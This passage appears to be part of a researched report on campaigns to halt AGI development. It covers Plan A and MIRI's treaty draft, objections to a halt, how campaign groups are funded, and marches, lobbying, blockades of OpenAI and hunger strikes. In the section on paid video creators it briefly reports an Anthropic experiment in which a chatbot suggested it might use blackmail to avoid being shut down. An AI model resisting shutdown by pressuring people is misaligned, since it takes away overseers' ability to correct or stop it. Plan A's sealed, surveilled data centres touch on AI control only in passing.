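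Under Plan A, the two countries would audit each other's data centres, and companies would publish how they train their most advanced models. Both governments would gradually raise a shared limit on AI capabilities, then pause development in the mid-2030s, when AI would be at about the level of the best human experts. Vast numbers of these AIs, working in sealed data centres under constant surveillance, would try to solve alignment. If they failed, the pause could continue indefinitely. If they succeeded, governments would eventually give AI systems the final say over nuclear weapons, as the blogger Scott Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* on Astral Codex Ten.

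MIRI wants to stop before anyone builds such systems. It calls relying on AI to solve alignment "an irresponsible gamble with immense stakes", because the early systems may not be trustworthy or good enough at the work. Alexander, who wrote a little of Plan A, thinks a halt meant to last several decades would probably collapse sooner. He points out that the last nuclear arms treaty between the United States and Russia expired in 2026, and that the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years. Still, the AI Futures Project said in an online discussion that a full shutdown "might even be better than Plan A".

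If Plan A collapsed, it could leave the world in more danger than before, as Forethought, a research group that broadly supports the plan, explains in *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*. The plan holds back software while the world keeps building chips, so there would be about 100 times as much computing power by 2033 and 10,000 times as much by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times faster. A hundredfold increase is two such steps, so the explosion would be about 25 times faster in 2033. By 2040 it would be roughly 600 times faster, so a process that might have taken a year would take less than a day.

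The plan aims to deter cheating by having each country put its new data centres where the other could destroy them. The United States would build in a country such as Mongolia, and China would build in a country such as Canada. Forethought doubts that either side would carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres and lose its own in return, or keep its own and join the race. A leader might prefer to race, especially one who had never been very worried about superintelligence.

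This is a serious problem for Plan A and a smaller one for MIRI's draft, which would ban the research and let the council cap chip production. But the draft leaves existing chips in place, so a country that broke out of the agreement could still move quickly. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, a post by a member of the plan's team, concedes that even a simple slowdown is not "robustly good", though probably better than nothing.

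### Would China carry on?

Alexander sums up the usual American objection: if the United States slows down alone, "China will continue its own research and gain a dangerous strategic advantage". MIRI largely agrees. It estimated that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, so its proposed agreement begins with both countries. Bernie Sanders's proposed ban would also direct the federal government to work with other countries, Axios reported.

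The reply answers the objection as Alexander states it, because a verified joint halt is not unilateral. But advocates of a halt must then show that China would sign. Alexander argues that China is behind, so an enforced tie would suit it. That is a reasonable guess about China's interests, but it is not evidence that Chinese leaders see them the same way. MIRI itself wrote that neither government was worried enough in mid-2025 to agree to a halt.

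Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first and then invite China to match it. He argues that Chinese progress largely depends on American progress, so slowing American development would also slow China's. If he is right, going first would disadvantage the United States much less than critics fear. Nobody will know how far China could get by itself until the United States slows down.

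Forethought worries instead that if Plan A collapsed, China would be in a much better position to win the race, which Forethought fears could end in a single global dictator. The plan would cut the American advantage in computing power from about ten to one to less than two to one, and published research would remove most of the rest. Forethought still considers this objection "far from decisive", because it thinks the plan would reduce the danger of an AI takeover by much more. MIRI admits that its own agreement would also give up the American lead.

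### Could anyone check?

Forethought is also sceptical about monitoring. It writes that "getting high reliability in an adversarial setting like this seems very difficult", particularly if a cheating government could use millions of expert-level AIs to look for weaknesses.

Supporters have a good reply for chips. A data centre with 100,000 advanced chips uses so much power that it's hard to hide, and MIRI thinks intelligence agencies could probably find one with 10,000. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters below 100 to be quite difficult to find. The AI Futures Project estimates that auditors could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a country would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage with the rest. These are the planners' own estimates, and nobody has tried to track chips this way. But they show that inspectors would only have to find enough chips to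 make cheating slow.

The monitoring equipment isn't ready. Alexander expects suitable devices to take one or two years, while MIRI thinks chips that governments could securely monitor from a distance are two to five years away. Until then, MIRI would rely on inspectors on site.

The reply is much weaker for research, because MIRI concedes that a handful of people with ordinary computers could work on a new approach to AI without anyone noticing. It is also weaker for existing models. MIRI's inspectors would mostly look for new training, because in August 2025 MIRI judged that the models of the time were not obviously capable enough to advance AI research much by themselves. A year later OpenAI released Astra, which its president thought might qualify as AGI. Once existing models can do serious AI research, inspectors have to check what people are using them for, which is harder than detecting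 a training run and, MIRI warns, might eventually become impossible. Whether a halt can be verified therefore depends partly on when it starts, and the delay since MIRI published its draft has probably made verification harder.

### Would delay cost lives?

Alexander writes that holding back technology, even in small doses, leads to "preventable poverty, misery, and mass death". He nonetheless supports Plan A and thinks AI is an exception. Critics who expect AI to cure diseases see every year of delay as a year of avoidable deaths.

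A rough calculation shows that the disagreement depends on how much risk a delay would remove. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would save all of them, which is the assumption most generous to opponents of a halt, each year of delay would mean 60 million preventable deaths. A 10 percent chance of killing all 8 billion people alive is an expected loss of 800 million lives. If a delay removed that risk entirely, it would be worth waiting up to about 13 years. If it only cut the risk from 10 percent to 9, it would be worth waiting up to about 16 months.

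The calculations leave out future generations, and anyone who includes those generations will accept a longer wait. The calculations also assume that only superintelligence can save these people. MIRI would allow specialised AI for drug discovery and diagnosis. Kokotajlo told Semafor, "We're not exactly de-growthers," and under Plan A, expert-level AI would be curing diseases by the mid-2030s.

So the reply depends on two unknowns: how much of the medical benefit could arrive without superintelligence, and how much safer a delay would make it. Plan A does better in this calculation than MIRI's draft. If most of the cures need superintelligence, a halt of several decades is hard to justify for the sake of people alive today, unless the risk is well above 10 percent.

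### Would enforcement give governments too much power?

Dean Ball was the main staff writer of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to 80,000 Hours. He later debated the Statement on Superintelligence with Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute on Liron Shapira's programme *Doom Debates*. Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years, and he worries about bioweapons and about how powerful AI companies could become. But he objects that enforcing a ban would concentrate power in governments. A halt would also require officials to act before the danger had appeared, and Ball told Rob Wiblin that government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive".

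Under MIRI's draft, governments would track researchers' jobs and forbid them to publish or teach certain ideas. In a footnote, MIRI suggests that countries might consider treating a deliberate attempt to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. MIRI accepts that a government could abuse such powers, but argues that the alternative is worse, because a private company would probably build superintelligence and leave one to ten people in control of it.

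This reply only shifts the burden of proof. It depends on somebody being able to control a superintelligence, which MIRI considers unlikely on the present course. It also won't persuade people who expect several competing companies to keep one another in check. MIRI suggests narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards, but listing them doesn't answer Ball's objection, which is about whether governments would respect such limits. Plan A does more to answer it, because each country would regulate its own companies, with no global regulator, and the public could see how companies trained their models.

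### Does talk of extinction crowd out present harms?

Some researchers in AI ethics think the campaigns focus on the wrong problem. Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues responded to the 2023 pause letter by arguing that talk of a future apocalypse distracts from what companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data.

Campaigners may answer that people can worry about both. MIRI adds that a halt would also help with mass unemployment and the misuse of powerful AI. This is true of harms that more capable systems would cause, but not of most of the harms the ethicists have in mind. MIRI would deliberately leave today's models running, so a halt would not fix a biased hiring system or help the workers who label its data, and those problems need separate laws.

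It is less clear that talk of extinction makes such laws harder to pass. People can at least campaign for both causes together, as they did in October's "freeze AI" walkout. The objection is strongest where the causes compete for something scarce, such as a legislature's time.

### Could someone else capture the movement?

Some people who want AGI stopped fear that the campaigns will build political support, then lose control of it to more experienced political operators. AI companies might set up an industry body to regulate themselves, win it a role in deciding which research is allowed, and use that role to block their competitors while continuing their own work as "safety research". Congress created the Interstate Commerce Commission in 1887 to restrain the American railways, but its critics argue that the railways similarly came to use it to limit competition.

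This could happen under either plan. MIRI's technical body could grant exceptions to the training limits, and companies would have strong reasons to lobby for them. Under Plan A, the existing AI companies would keep building models up to the ceiling, so they would want to influence where it was set.

Campaigners reply that a precise demand makes a substitution easy to spot, but this helps only the groups that have one. MIRI's supporters would notice if a government raised the limit from 10^24 operations to 10^27, but someone who signed Team Human's call for "a global slowdown" would have trouble saying whether a weak agreement met that demand. Another reply is that even a captured regulator might slow the race more than no regulator would. That may be true at first, but companies that had shaped the rules would be harder to restrain later. The risk is a good reason for campaigners to be specific,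 but a weaker reason to stop campaigning, because public concern about AI is growing anyway and the same operators could exploit it even if the campaigns stopped.

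## How are the campaigns organised and funded, and what do they do within the law?

Groups with very little money organise most of the marches. PauseAI ran for three years on less than $600,000, while the Future of Life Institute planned to spend twice that in a single year on online content about AI. People often disagree about whether the movement is grassroots because they have different groups in mind.

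### The organisations and their money

| Organisation | Structure | What is known about its money |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | Small paid team coordinating volunteer chapters | Less than $600,000 in total from 2023 to mid-2026 |
| PauseAI UK | National chapter that now raises its own funds | Costs of about £100,000 a year |
| ControlAI | Professional non-profit that lobbies in several countries | A budget roughly ten times PauseAI's, by PauseAI's estimate |
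| Future of Life Institute | American non-profit | A cryptocurrency gift worth several hundred million dollars in 2021 |
| Center for AI Safety | American non-profit that combines research and advocacy | Grants of several million dollars from Dustin Moskovitz's foundation in 2022 and 2023 |
| Humans in Control | American charity with a linked political arm | No budget given when it announced a new director in August 2026 |

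PauseAI started in 2023 as an online chat server. By 2025 a leadership team of around twenty people set its direction, with different members attending each meeting. In December 2025 it began switching to a small paid team that answers to a board. Maxime Fournes, the chief executive, had worked in machine learning for about ten years and then volunteered full-time for two, mostly building the French chapter. National chapters run their own affairs, but they agree to a code of conduct, pass important press requests to the central organisation, and use the name under a licence that it can withdraw. The licence is one of PauseAI's main protections against the kind of takeover that some of its sympathisers fear.

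The group reports these figures itself, and some are less reliable than they look. It claims an organised presence in more than 15 countries, but its first coordinated campaign, in the first half of 2026, involved 12 national groups, which is probably the better count of chapters that can act together. Its "thousands" of supporters and volunteers include people who have only signed up as well as those who organise. The spending figure excludes PauseAI US, an independent charity led by Holly Elmore that had about 30 local groups in 2026 and wanted about 75 by the end of the year.

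PauseAI is short of money. In mid-2026 it expected to run out in October, until it received a sizeable donation that was expected to keep it going for about two more months. The British chapter was in a worse position, because the global organisation had paid all the chapter's bills and could do so only until the end of June. The chapter's first appeal raised about £5,000 from individuals, a twentieth of what it needs each year. It still held its largest march in November.

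The two budgets are also a little hard to reconcile. £100,000 is about $130,000, and PauseAI as a whole averaged $200,000 a year. Either its spending has risen a lot since the early days or most of it has gone to London.

ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Center for AI Safety are much richer, though their finances are harder to compare. American non-profits must publish tax returns that show their income, but they can keep most donors' names private. Some large donors are publicly known. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made the 2021 gift to the Future of Life Institute. Jaan Tallinn, an early Skype engineer, helped found the institute. Moskovitz, who co-founded Facebook, gives through a foundation now called Coefficient Giving.

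Humans in Control is the newest of these groups and the most like an ordinary American political campaign. Vael Gates founded it in January 2026 and handed it over on 10 August to Jon Warnow, a co-founder of the climate group 350.org. The campaign uses what organisers call a snowflake model, in which paid staff train volunteer leaders, who recruit and lead teams of their own. It is recruiting in the states that vote early in the 2028 presidential primaries and particularly wants students, parents, and people from small towns. Its leaders admit it is too early to tell whether the teams will keep going without staff support.

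### Marches

PauseAI uses marches mainly to show politicians how many people care about AI risk and how much effort they are willing to make. The idea comes from the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that movements impress those in power by displaying worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Marches also bring press coverage and give volunteers a reason to meet.

The London march of late February 2026 is the best-documented case. Transformer's *Scream if you want to move slower!* estimated that 300 people were there at the peak. It traced the figure of 500 in some accounts, which is too high, to Pull the Plug, one of the organisers, which was counting everyone who came during the day, including to a discussion afterwards. Platformer's *Inside the backlash to the AI war machine* attributed the figure of 500 to the organisers.

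By its own account, PauseAI drew only about half of the marchers, the same number as Pull the Plug, a group founded a few months earlier. Pull the Plug was started by Frieda Lurken, who had helped to start Extinction Rebellion, and Harry Atkinson, a former film story editor. They wanted citizens' assemblies with legal power over AI. Many of the marchers who spoke to Transformer mentioned data centres and water. Three picture-book authors and illustrators had come because AI companies were using their work.

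PauseAI later said that during the closing discussion, people who had come because of AI's present harms converged on its demand for a pause. But one participant recalls that people sat at tables of about eight and listed their worries, including extinction, and that nobody seemed to change their mind. The organisers had agreed on the pause demand before the march began. The march shows that the groups can work together, but it is poor evidence that everyone in the crowd wants AGI stopped.

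| Date | Place | Turnout | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | London | 2 | Foot |
| Summer 2025 | London | A few dozen | Transformer |
| Late February 2026 | London | About 300 | Transformer |
| 21 March 2026 | San Francisco | Dozens | Campbell |
| 11 July 2026 | San Francisco | Hundreds | Hunter |
| 17 September 2026 | San Francisco | About two dozen | Torrez |
| 21 November 2026 | London | "Hundreds" to about 1,000 | Anadolu Ajansı, Mills |

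In the first half of 2026, PauseAI UK wrote that attendance at its protests was doubling "very" roughly every seven months. The November march is a fair test of this estimate because it happened afterwards. At that rate, a crowd of 300 in late February would have grown to about 720 by the march on 21 November. A crowd of 1,000 would imply a doubling time of about five months. If "hundreds" meant 500, the doubling time would be closer to a year.

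The claim has held up reasonably well, and on the higher count it was too cautious, but the figures don't establish a steady rate of growth. The series includes only a handful of marches, mostly the record-breaking ones, and it starts from two people, when one more person would have been a 50 percent increase. Half of the February crowd belonged to another group. The November march came ten weeks after Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic led to widespread news coverage of extinction, so a one-off jump would fit the numbers about as well as a steady curve.

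PauseAI UK has imagined a march of a million people that would force a prime minister to open negotiations. Growing from 1,000 people to a million would take ten doublings. At seven months per doubling, the march would happen in autumn 2032, which many campaigners think would be too late. PauseAI UK's scenario relies on a serious but survivable AI disaster to bring people out sooner, so steady growth matters less than having an organisation ready when the disaster comes.

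Turnout at protests in San Francisco has shown no steady trend. *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI* (Campbell, 2026) reports that Stop the AI Race, a group led by the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi, drew dozens of people to the three companies' offices on 21 March. *Photos* (Hunter, 2026) reports that hundreds marched from OpenAI's headquarters to those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 11 July. Coxon's later posts had an audience of more than 100 million, but the rally nine days after them drew about two dozen people.

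Timing partly explains the turnout. The July march was on a Saturday, while the September rally was on a Thursday morning outside a business conference. The October walkout, which brought a similar number of people to OpenAI's office, was on a Tuesday. But that much publicity might have been expected to draw a larger crowd, even on a Thursday.

London had the same problem on a larger scale. Tens of thousands of people signed up to PauseAI UK in September, but at most one in twenty of them joined the November march, even assuming every marcher was a new recruit. PauseAI's organisers expected something like this. They cite the sociologist Doug McAdam, who studied applicants to Freedom Summer, the dangerous 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. Nearly all the applicants believed in the cause, but those who went were more likely to have friends who were going and to have organised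 before. If the same is true of AI campaigns, a viral post will attract many sign-ups, but local groups will have to get people to march.

### Meetings with legislators

In February 2026 Saskia Bricmont, a member of the European Parliament, told PauseAI's organisers that she agreed with them but needed more public support before she could act. PauseAI has built its whole strategy around that problem. Experts from groups such as ControlAI can convince politicians that the danger is real, but those politicians must still oppose a powerful industry, and will hesitate if voters never mention the subject. Letters and visits from constituents are meant to make it safer to act. Legislators' staff mostly notice how many people wrote and how much trouble they took, so constituents don't need to be eloquent.

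Some evidence suggests that very few people write to politicians about AI. When one Australian volunteer first met a politician's adviser, the adviser said that no constituent had ever raised AI, although polls showed most Australians were worried about it. In Tasmania, one letter was enough to get a meeting. A few persistent volunteers can therefore get a hearing, at least where nobody else is asking for one, but letters may become less effective as more people write.

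PauseAI US organised the best-described round of meetings with congressional offices, for at least sixty volunteers at a training conference in Washington in 2026, some from Idaho and Alaska. The volunteers first asked each office to support a treaty halting frontier AI, then to speak publicly about the risk of extinction. If an office was unwilling to go that far, they asked it to support a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal that would require evaluations of advanced AI. They also had separate requests for members of particular committees and a prepared answer to the objection about China.

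One participant thought meetings worked best when two people shared the job. In the office of Veronica Escobar, a Democrat from El Paso, a MIRI employee explained the danger and PauseAI US's organising director handled the policy. Escobar was held up by a vote and could only say hello. The same participant found it hard to judge how any of the meetings had gone, because being polite to everyone is part of a staffer's job. A legislator's later votes and speeches are much better evidence of whether the lobbying worked than the number of meetings, which shows how hard a group is working.

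British volunteers have been more directly involved in parliamentary business. PauseAI UK proposed and helped organise a debate on AI safety in Parliament's Westminster Hall in December 2025. It sent every MP a memo beforehand and drafted some of the speeches. Westminster Hall debates don't make law, but a minister must attend and respond. ControlAI works more like a conventional lobbying firm, drafting bills and providing professional briefings.

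PauseAI UK wants 20 volunteers in every constituency to email their MP and visit together. Its model is the American sugar industry, whose workers and suppliers can keep calling a congressional office for weeks. Covering Britain's 650 constituencies would take 13,000 volunteers, about thirteen times the highest estimate of attendance at the November march. The comparison with sugar is also slightly generous to the campaign, because people who make pumps for sugar mills have a lasting reason to protect their jobs, while a volunteer's worry about AI may fade once the subject is less in the news.

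Humans in Control plans to pressure candidates during the 2028 primaries, while they are still deciding their positions on AI. Its volunteers would go to campaign events and ask each candidate what they intend to do about it. American law limits charities' political activity, so the group has two legal arms. The charity pays for training and public education, and the political arm pays for work with candidates that the charity can't legally fund.

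The group's immediate aim is for whoever wins the 2028 presidential election to take executive action in early 2029. This timetable is realistic for building an organisation, but hard to reconcile with the fears of people like Coxon, who wrote that AI researchers think AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On that view, the new president would have less than two years to do anything useful. The group supports efforts to get safeguards from the current administration, but aims most of its own work at the next one.

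### Open letters

An open letter is cheap to organise, and famous signatories get it into the news. The Future of Life Institute's letters are the best known, but PauseAI UK's letter to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, is a clearer example of how a small group can use one.

In the letter, sent in August 2025, more than 60 British politicians accused the company of breaking its safety promises. *Time* covered the letter and established that DeepMind had not let the British government's AI Security Institute test its Gemini 2.5 Pro model before release. Google gave the institute early access to its next major model. PauseAI UK claims part of the credit, but the timing alone is not enough to show that its campaign influenced Google.

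From the letter, PauseAI UK also learned which politicians would put their names to a complaint about an AI company, and several of them spoke in the Westminster Hall debate four months later. But the complaint was about a broken promise, so even a politician who opposes any halt could have signed it. PauseAI UK says it chooses some of these narrower causes partly to build its influence and credibility. This is a reasonable way to gain access to politicians, as long as nobody later counts the signatures as support for a pause.

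### Paying video creators

Wealthy donors who feared AI catastrophe spent most of the past decade trying to convince elites. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity* reports that they put hundreds of millions of dollars into non-profits and grants, which sent many people into AI labs, universities, think tanks and the federal government. Some of the groups have recently started paying to reach the wider public.

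All the videos on ControlAI's own YouTube channel received just over 8,000 views in 2025 and 2026. One paid collaboration with a YouTube creator got 1.6 million views, and an episode of the science programme *SciShow* that ControlAI sponsored got 1.8 million. Together, those two videos got more than 400 times as many views as ControlAI's own channel.

The Future of Life Institute funds this kind of work on a larger scale. It has funded 30 projects since launching a digital media programme in 2025 and, according to its application form, plans to spend $100,000 a month. Another scheme, the Frame Fellowship, took about a dozen established creators through an eight-week course in Berkeley. At least 60 percent of what they posted during the course had to concern AI's impact on society. Posts about automation at work counted as well as posts about catastrophe, so the organisers were promoting attention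 to the subject more than a particular conclusion.

The number of views a video gets doesn't show how many people it persuaded. Hank Green, who made the sponsored *SciShow* episode, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that he leans towards thinking "it's silly to think AI would kill us". If the video's own presenter wasn't persuaded, many viewers may not be either.

Creators also depend on what gets clicks. Drew Spartz, who runs a YouTube channel about AI safety called Species, made a video about an Anthropic experiment in which a chatbot suggested it might resort to blackmail to avoid being shut down. Hardly anyone watched it until Spartz changed "blackmail" in the title to "murder", based on a detail deep in Anthropic's paper. The video went on to get 10 million views. When the most frightening details attract the most views, viewers will tend to get a more frightening picture than the paper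 would give them, even if those details are true.

Team Human relies on the names of online creators. Mark Rober, Kurzgesagt and others with a combined 300 million subscribers have signed its petition for a slowdown. That total counts people more than once if they follow several of the channels, and Rober alone accounts for 83 million of it. Team Human asks for a postcode so that it can pass each American's signature to the member of Congress who represents them, and the Center for AI Safety promised to deliver the petition to lawmakers in Washington and Brussels in the autumn of 2026.

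### Pressure on one company

On 18 November 2026, as Anthropic prepared to sell shares to the public, scientists and other public figures signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Signatories accused the company of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also pointed to Anthropic's February 2026 decision to drop its promises to pause unilaterally. The Next Web, a technology news site, listed the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker and the Future of Life Institute's president, Max Tegmark, among the signatories. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

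Anthropic is an obvious target for this tactic because its founders promised to be more careful than their rivals, and a reputation for caution helps the company with recruits, customers and regulators. A competitor that never made such promises could more easily dismiss the accusation. The accusation also came just as investors were deciding whether to buy.

Signatories ranged from safety researchers to accelerationists, who want AI to develop faster. They can agree that Anthropic is hypocritical while wanting opposite things done about it, so the list, though broad, can't be read as support for a halt. Targeting one company is also risky. If customers and engineers left Anthropic for OpenAI or Google, the race would continue with a different leader, and other companies might conclude that it's safer never to make safety promises.

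### Did wealthy donors manufacture the alarm?

David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, has blamed a "Doomer Industrial Complex" for Americans' dislike of AI. Political groups backed by Meta, OpenAI and allies of Trump say the campaigners want rules that would favour Anthropic. Eastman called the protests of September 2026 "manufactured".

The critics have some good evidence. The donors and the hundreds of millions of dollars are real, and sponsors pay for some of the most-watched videos about AI risk. Moskovitz and Tallinn, two of the movement's most influential funders, were also early investors in Anthropic. Someone who learned this after watching a cheerful science video could reasonably feel manipulated.

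Most of the money went to things other than street protests. A donor trying to fake a mass movement would be unlikely to have left PauseAI a few months from closing, or its most successful chapter appealing for £100,000. Eastman herself described the San Francisco marchers as "a small but vocal contingent".

The volunteers' own accounts don't suggest a hired crowd either. One software developer quit his job in March 2026 to work for PauseAI unpaid. A maths teacher with no political connections helped to found the Australian branch and started emailing politicians. The novelist Robin Sloan joined the July march in San Francisco because he admired its demand that each company's chief executive commit to pausing if all the others did. In *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*, Sloan (2026) wrote that he would have stayed away from a march organised around a vague "AI BAD". These few people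 chose to share their accounts and are not a random sample, so their reasons can't show why others took part.

The Seismic Foundation, a group of marketing specialists who work on AI safety, found that people ranked extinction last among their worries about AI, behind lost jobs and damage to human relationships. The finding is easier to believe because it is awkward for the foundation's own cause. It also suggests that donors did not manufacture the public's alarm, since they would presumably have focused it on extinction, the risk they were paying to publicise. Even within the movement, an organiser in Australia estimates that about half of the people who join are much less interested in extinction than in other complaints about AI.

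That was before September 2026, when warnings about extinction did reach a mass audience. ControlAI's two big paid videos had 3.4 million views between them. Coxon's posts had more than 100 million, and he wasn't selling anything. Years of funded research and advocacy may have helped make his warning sound credible, or influenced what he and his colleagues believed. This is the most plausible version of the critics' argument, but it is very hard to test. It also applies to almost any idea that has ever been funded, including the idea that AI should be left alone, which several well-funded political groups support.

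Later events count against the claim that donors were protecting their shares in Anthropic. The Center for AI Safety, which had taken millions from Moskovitz's foundation, organised the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, and Tegmark signed it although Tallinn had co-founded his institute. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former OpenAI researcher behind Plan A, worries about a subtler influence. He thinks many people in AI safety are too close to the companies and too reluctant to propose anything that would seriously hurt them.

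Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, makes a better case against the funding. She argues that money given to both sides has polarised the field, so that politicians either embrace or reject "AI safety", while harm to people's civil rights gets too little attention. This can happen even if everyone involved is sincere. Donors can't easily make the public afraid of AI, but they can decide which fears think tanks, draft bills and sponsored videos address.

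More of the campaigns' funding may soon come from employees of AI labs. Once Anthropic's shares are publicly traded, its employees will be able to sell theirs, and some of them already fear what they are building. Humans in Control accepts donations from staff at frontier AI companies but not from founders or top executives. Other groups will have to decide whether to adopt the same policy. Critics will say that the industry controls any campaign that takes the money, but PauseAI, which runs on $200,000 a year, may find it hard to refuse.

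## What followed when activists broke the law, and when others turned to violence?

PauseAI requires its volunteers to obey the law. Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter wanted to break it peacefully, so Holly Elmore of PauseAI US "kicked them out", she told Goldman (2026) in *Pause AI and Stop AI*. The two men then founded Stop AI, whose members have since chained OpenAI's doors shut and gone to jail for it. Hunger strikes, by contrast, are legal and endanger only the person fasting. The firebombing of Sam Altman's home in April 2026 has little in common with either tactic. Prosecutors have charged a man who both groups say was never a member.

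### Blockading OpenAI

In October 2024 Stop AI announced that its members would sit outside the gate of an OpenAI office in San Francisco, and return after every arrest until a court kept them in custody. They planned to plead necessity at trial, a defence that excuses a crime committed to prevent a greater harm. The organisers hoped that an acquittal would let them keep blocking the entrance.

The blockade that led to a trial took place on 22 February 2025. Reichstadter chained the front doors of OpenAI's headquarters shut, according to KQED's *OpenAI critic arrested for SF protest ahead of activist group's criminal trial*. He and several others sat down in front of the doors. The San Francisco District Attorney's *Jury Convicts Woman of Trespassing and Interfering With Business After Chaining Doors* (2026) says police offered to let them keep protesting if they moved a few feet to the public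 sidewalk. They refused, so the officers cited them and cut the chain.

It was a Saturday, and the offices were closed. Kirchner had announced through a bullhorn that the group would try to stop OpenAI from building AGI, but locking an empty building can't have delayed the company much. The action makes more sense as a way to get attention. The defendants treated the court case the same way, admitting the facts and saying they were going to trial to publicise their cause.

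One of the defendants, Wynd Kaufmyn, had taught computer science at City College of San Francisco for more than 40 years. In November 2025 she said that she and her co-defendants saw a credible risk of human extinction within one to three years, and asked what anyone else who believed that would do. Besides such a belief, a necessity defence normally requires an immediate danger, no lawful alternative, and some prospect that the act will prevent the harm. A Saturday blockade is unlikely to meet the last requirement, even if Kaufmyn is right about the danger.

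The defence wanted Altman to testify, and an investigator served him with a subpoena on stage at a San Francisco theatre in November 2025. This got Stop AI more national coverage than any of its blockades. A judge threw out the subpoena in December, according to Gazetteer SF's *A Stop AI activist is standing trial after blockading OpenAI HQ*. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, did testify as an expert witness.

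In June 2026 the jury convicted Kaufmyn, then 68, of four misdemeanours: interfering with a business, trespassing with intent to interfere with one, unlawful assembly, and refusing to disperse. Her lawyer said the judge later dismissed the first on free-speech grounds. Gazetteer SF's *Stop AI protestor sentenced to jail, hopes to reconnect with Rafael Mandelman* reported that she was sentenced to 14 days and would serve seven, starting on 14 August. The judge also fined her, with the option of working off the fines through 128 hours of community service, and ordered her to stay at least 20 yards from OpenAI's headquarters.

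Democracy Now!'s *AI Superintelligence Is Not a Tool, It's an Adversary Threatening Humanity* reports that Kaufmyn is believed to be the first person imprisoned for protesting AI development. She may be the first to serve a sentence for it, but Reichstadter had already been in jail. Police arrested him in December 2025 for allegedly violating a court order by returning to OpenAI, and he was held without bond. In February 2026 he was still awaiting trial over the blockades, according to Morgan (2026), who interviewed several of the activists for the magazine UnHerd.

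Stop AI had promised the first trial at which ordinary jurors would be "asked about the extinction threat". The jurors had to decide only whether Kaufmyn had committed four minor offences, so their verdict is not evidence about whether AI is dangerous. The District Attorney, Brooke Jenkins, also read too much into it. She called the verdict a "resounding message" against protesters who endanger public safety, though her office mentioned no injuries or violence in its own account of the blockade.

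About 20 people attended the press conference on the first day of the Stop AI trial, and Gazetteer SF was the only news outlet to respond to the emailed invitation. The group has since turned its attention to City Hall, where Kaufmyn hopes to win over the president of the board of supervisors, an old acquaintance. The supervisors might pass a sympathetic resolution, but a city government can't impose the permanent international ban that the group wants.

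On 10 August 2026, four days before Kaufmyn was due in jail, about 13 students occupied OpenAI's lobbying office in Washington. They stayed for two hours before they were removed, according to *Protesters Arrested After Storming OpenAI Lobbying Office* (Wilkins, 2026).

### The 3.5% rule

Stop AI claims on its website that non-violent movements "can meet their goals quickly" when enough people take part. Activists often cite the 3.5% rule, the claim that a non-violent movement succeeds once 3.5% of the population joins.

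The 3.5 percent figure comes from the political scientist Erica Chenoweth. In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), Chenoweth and Maria Stephan compared 323 violent and non-violent campaigns between 1900 and 2006, and found that the non-violent ones succeeded about twice as often. Chenoweth later noticed that every campaign in the data had succeeded if at least 3.5 percent of the population actively took part at its peak. Blog for Arizona's *The 3.5% rule won't save us, but here's what might* stresses that this counts only people who take part in actions such as marches, strikes and boycotts, not those who merely sympathise.

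These campaigns aimed to bring down a government or win independence. A dictator can fall in a week if soldiers stop obeying orders, whereas Stop AI needs existing governments to pass a law, enforce it permanently and persuade the rest of the world to do the same. Very large movements also probably had popular causes to begin with, so their size may be partly a sign that they were going to succeed rather than the reason they did. In a 2020 paper of "cautionary updates", Chenoweth described the figure as a rule of thumb and identified two campaigns that passed the threshold and failed, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011.

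In the United States, 3.5 percent of the population is about 12 million people, and Stop AI's events draw about 20. Congress would listen to a movement of 12 million whether or not the rule is true. The research supports the group's insistence on non-violence better than it supports any particular recruitment target.

### The hunger strikes of September 2025

At the start of September 2025, Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's headquarters in San Francisco. He was 45 and had run a jewellery business in Florida. In *Man Goes on Hunger Strike in San Francisco* (Zhou, 2025), he said he had put a 20-year career on hold to warn people about advanced AI. In 2022 he had fasted for two weeks outside a Miami mayor's office over climate change.

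Reichstadter was acting on his own. According to Morgan, he had left Stop AI in August after internal disputes, but the group later said it had removed him. He asked Anthropic's managers and employees to stop their "reckless actions" and repair the harm they had done. He also wanted the chief executive, Dario Amodei, to meet him, acknowledge that AI could wipe out humanity, and call for an end to its development.

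A few days later the filmmaker Michaël Trazzi began a fast outside Google DeepMind's London headquarters. He wanted the company's head, Demis Hassabis, to say publicly that DeepMind would stop developing frontier models if every other major AI company agreed to stop too. This was easier to meet than Reichstadter's demand that Anthropic give up its business while its rivals carried on, because Hassabis could have made the promise without losing ground to a competitor. Trazzi later took the same idea to the marches he organised in San Francisco.

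Trazzi ended his hunger strike after about a week. Reichstadter lasted 30 days on vitamins and electrolytes, and said he stopped because his "body was beginning to shut down". Business Insider, Futurism and The Verge covered the strikes, but neither AI company responded.

Most of the movement's marches have needed far more participants to get as much press as the two hunger strikers did. But a hunger strike puts pressure on its target only if the target expects to be blamed for a death. Anthropic and DeepMind could wait, and both strikers stopped before the fasts became fatal. Hunger strikes are also hard to repeat, because they are dangerous and journalists are less likely to cover the tenth than the first.

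### The threats of November 2025

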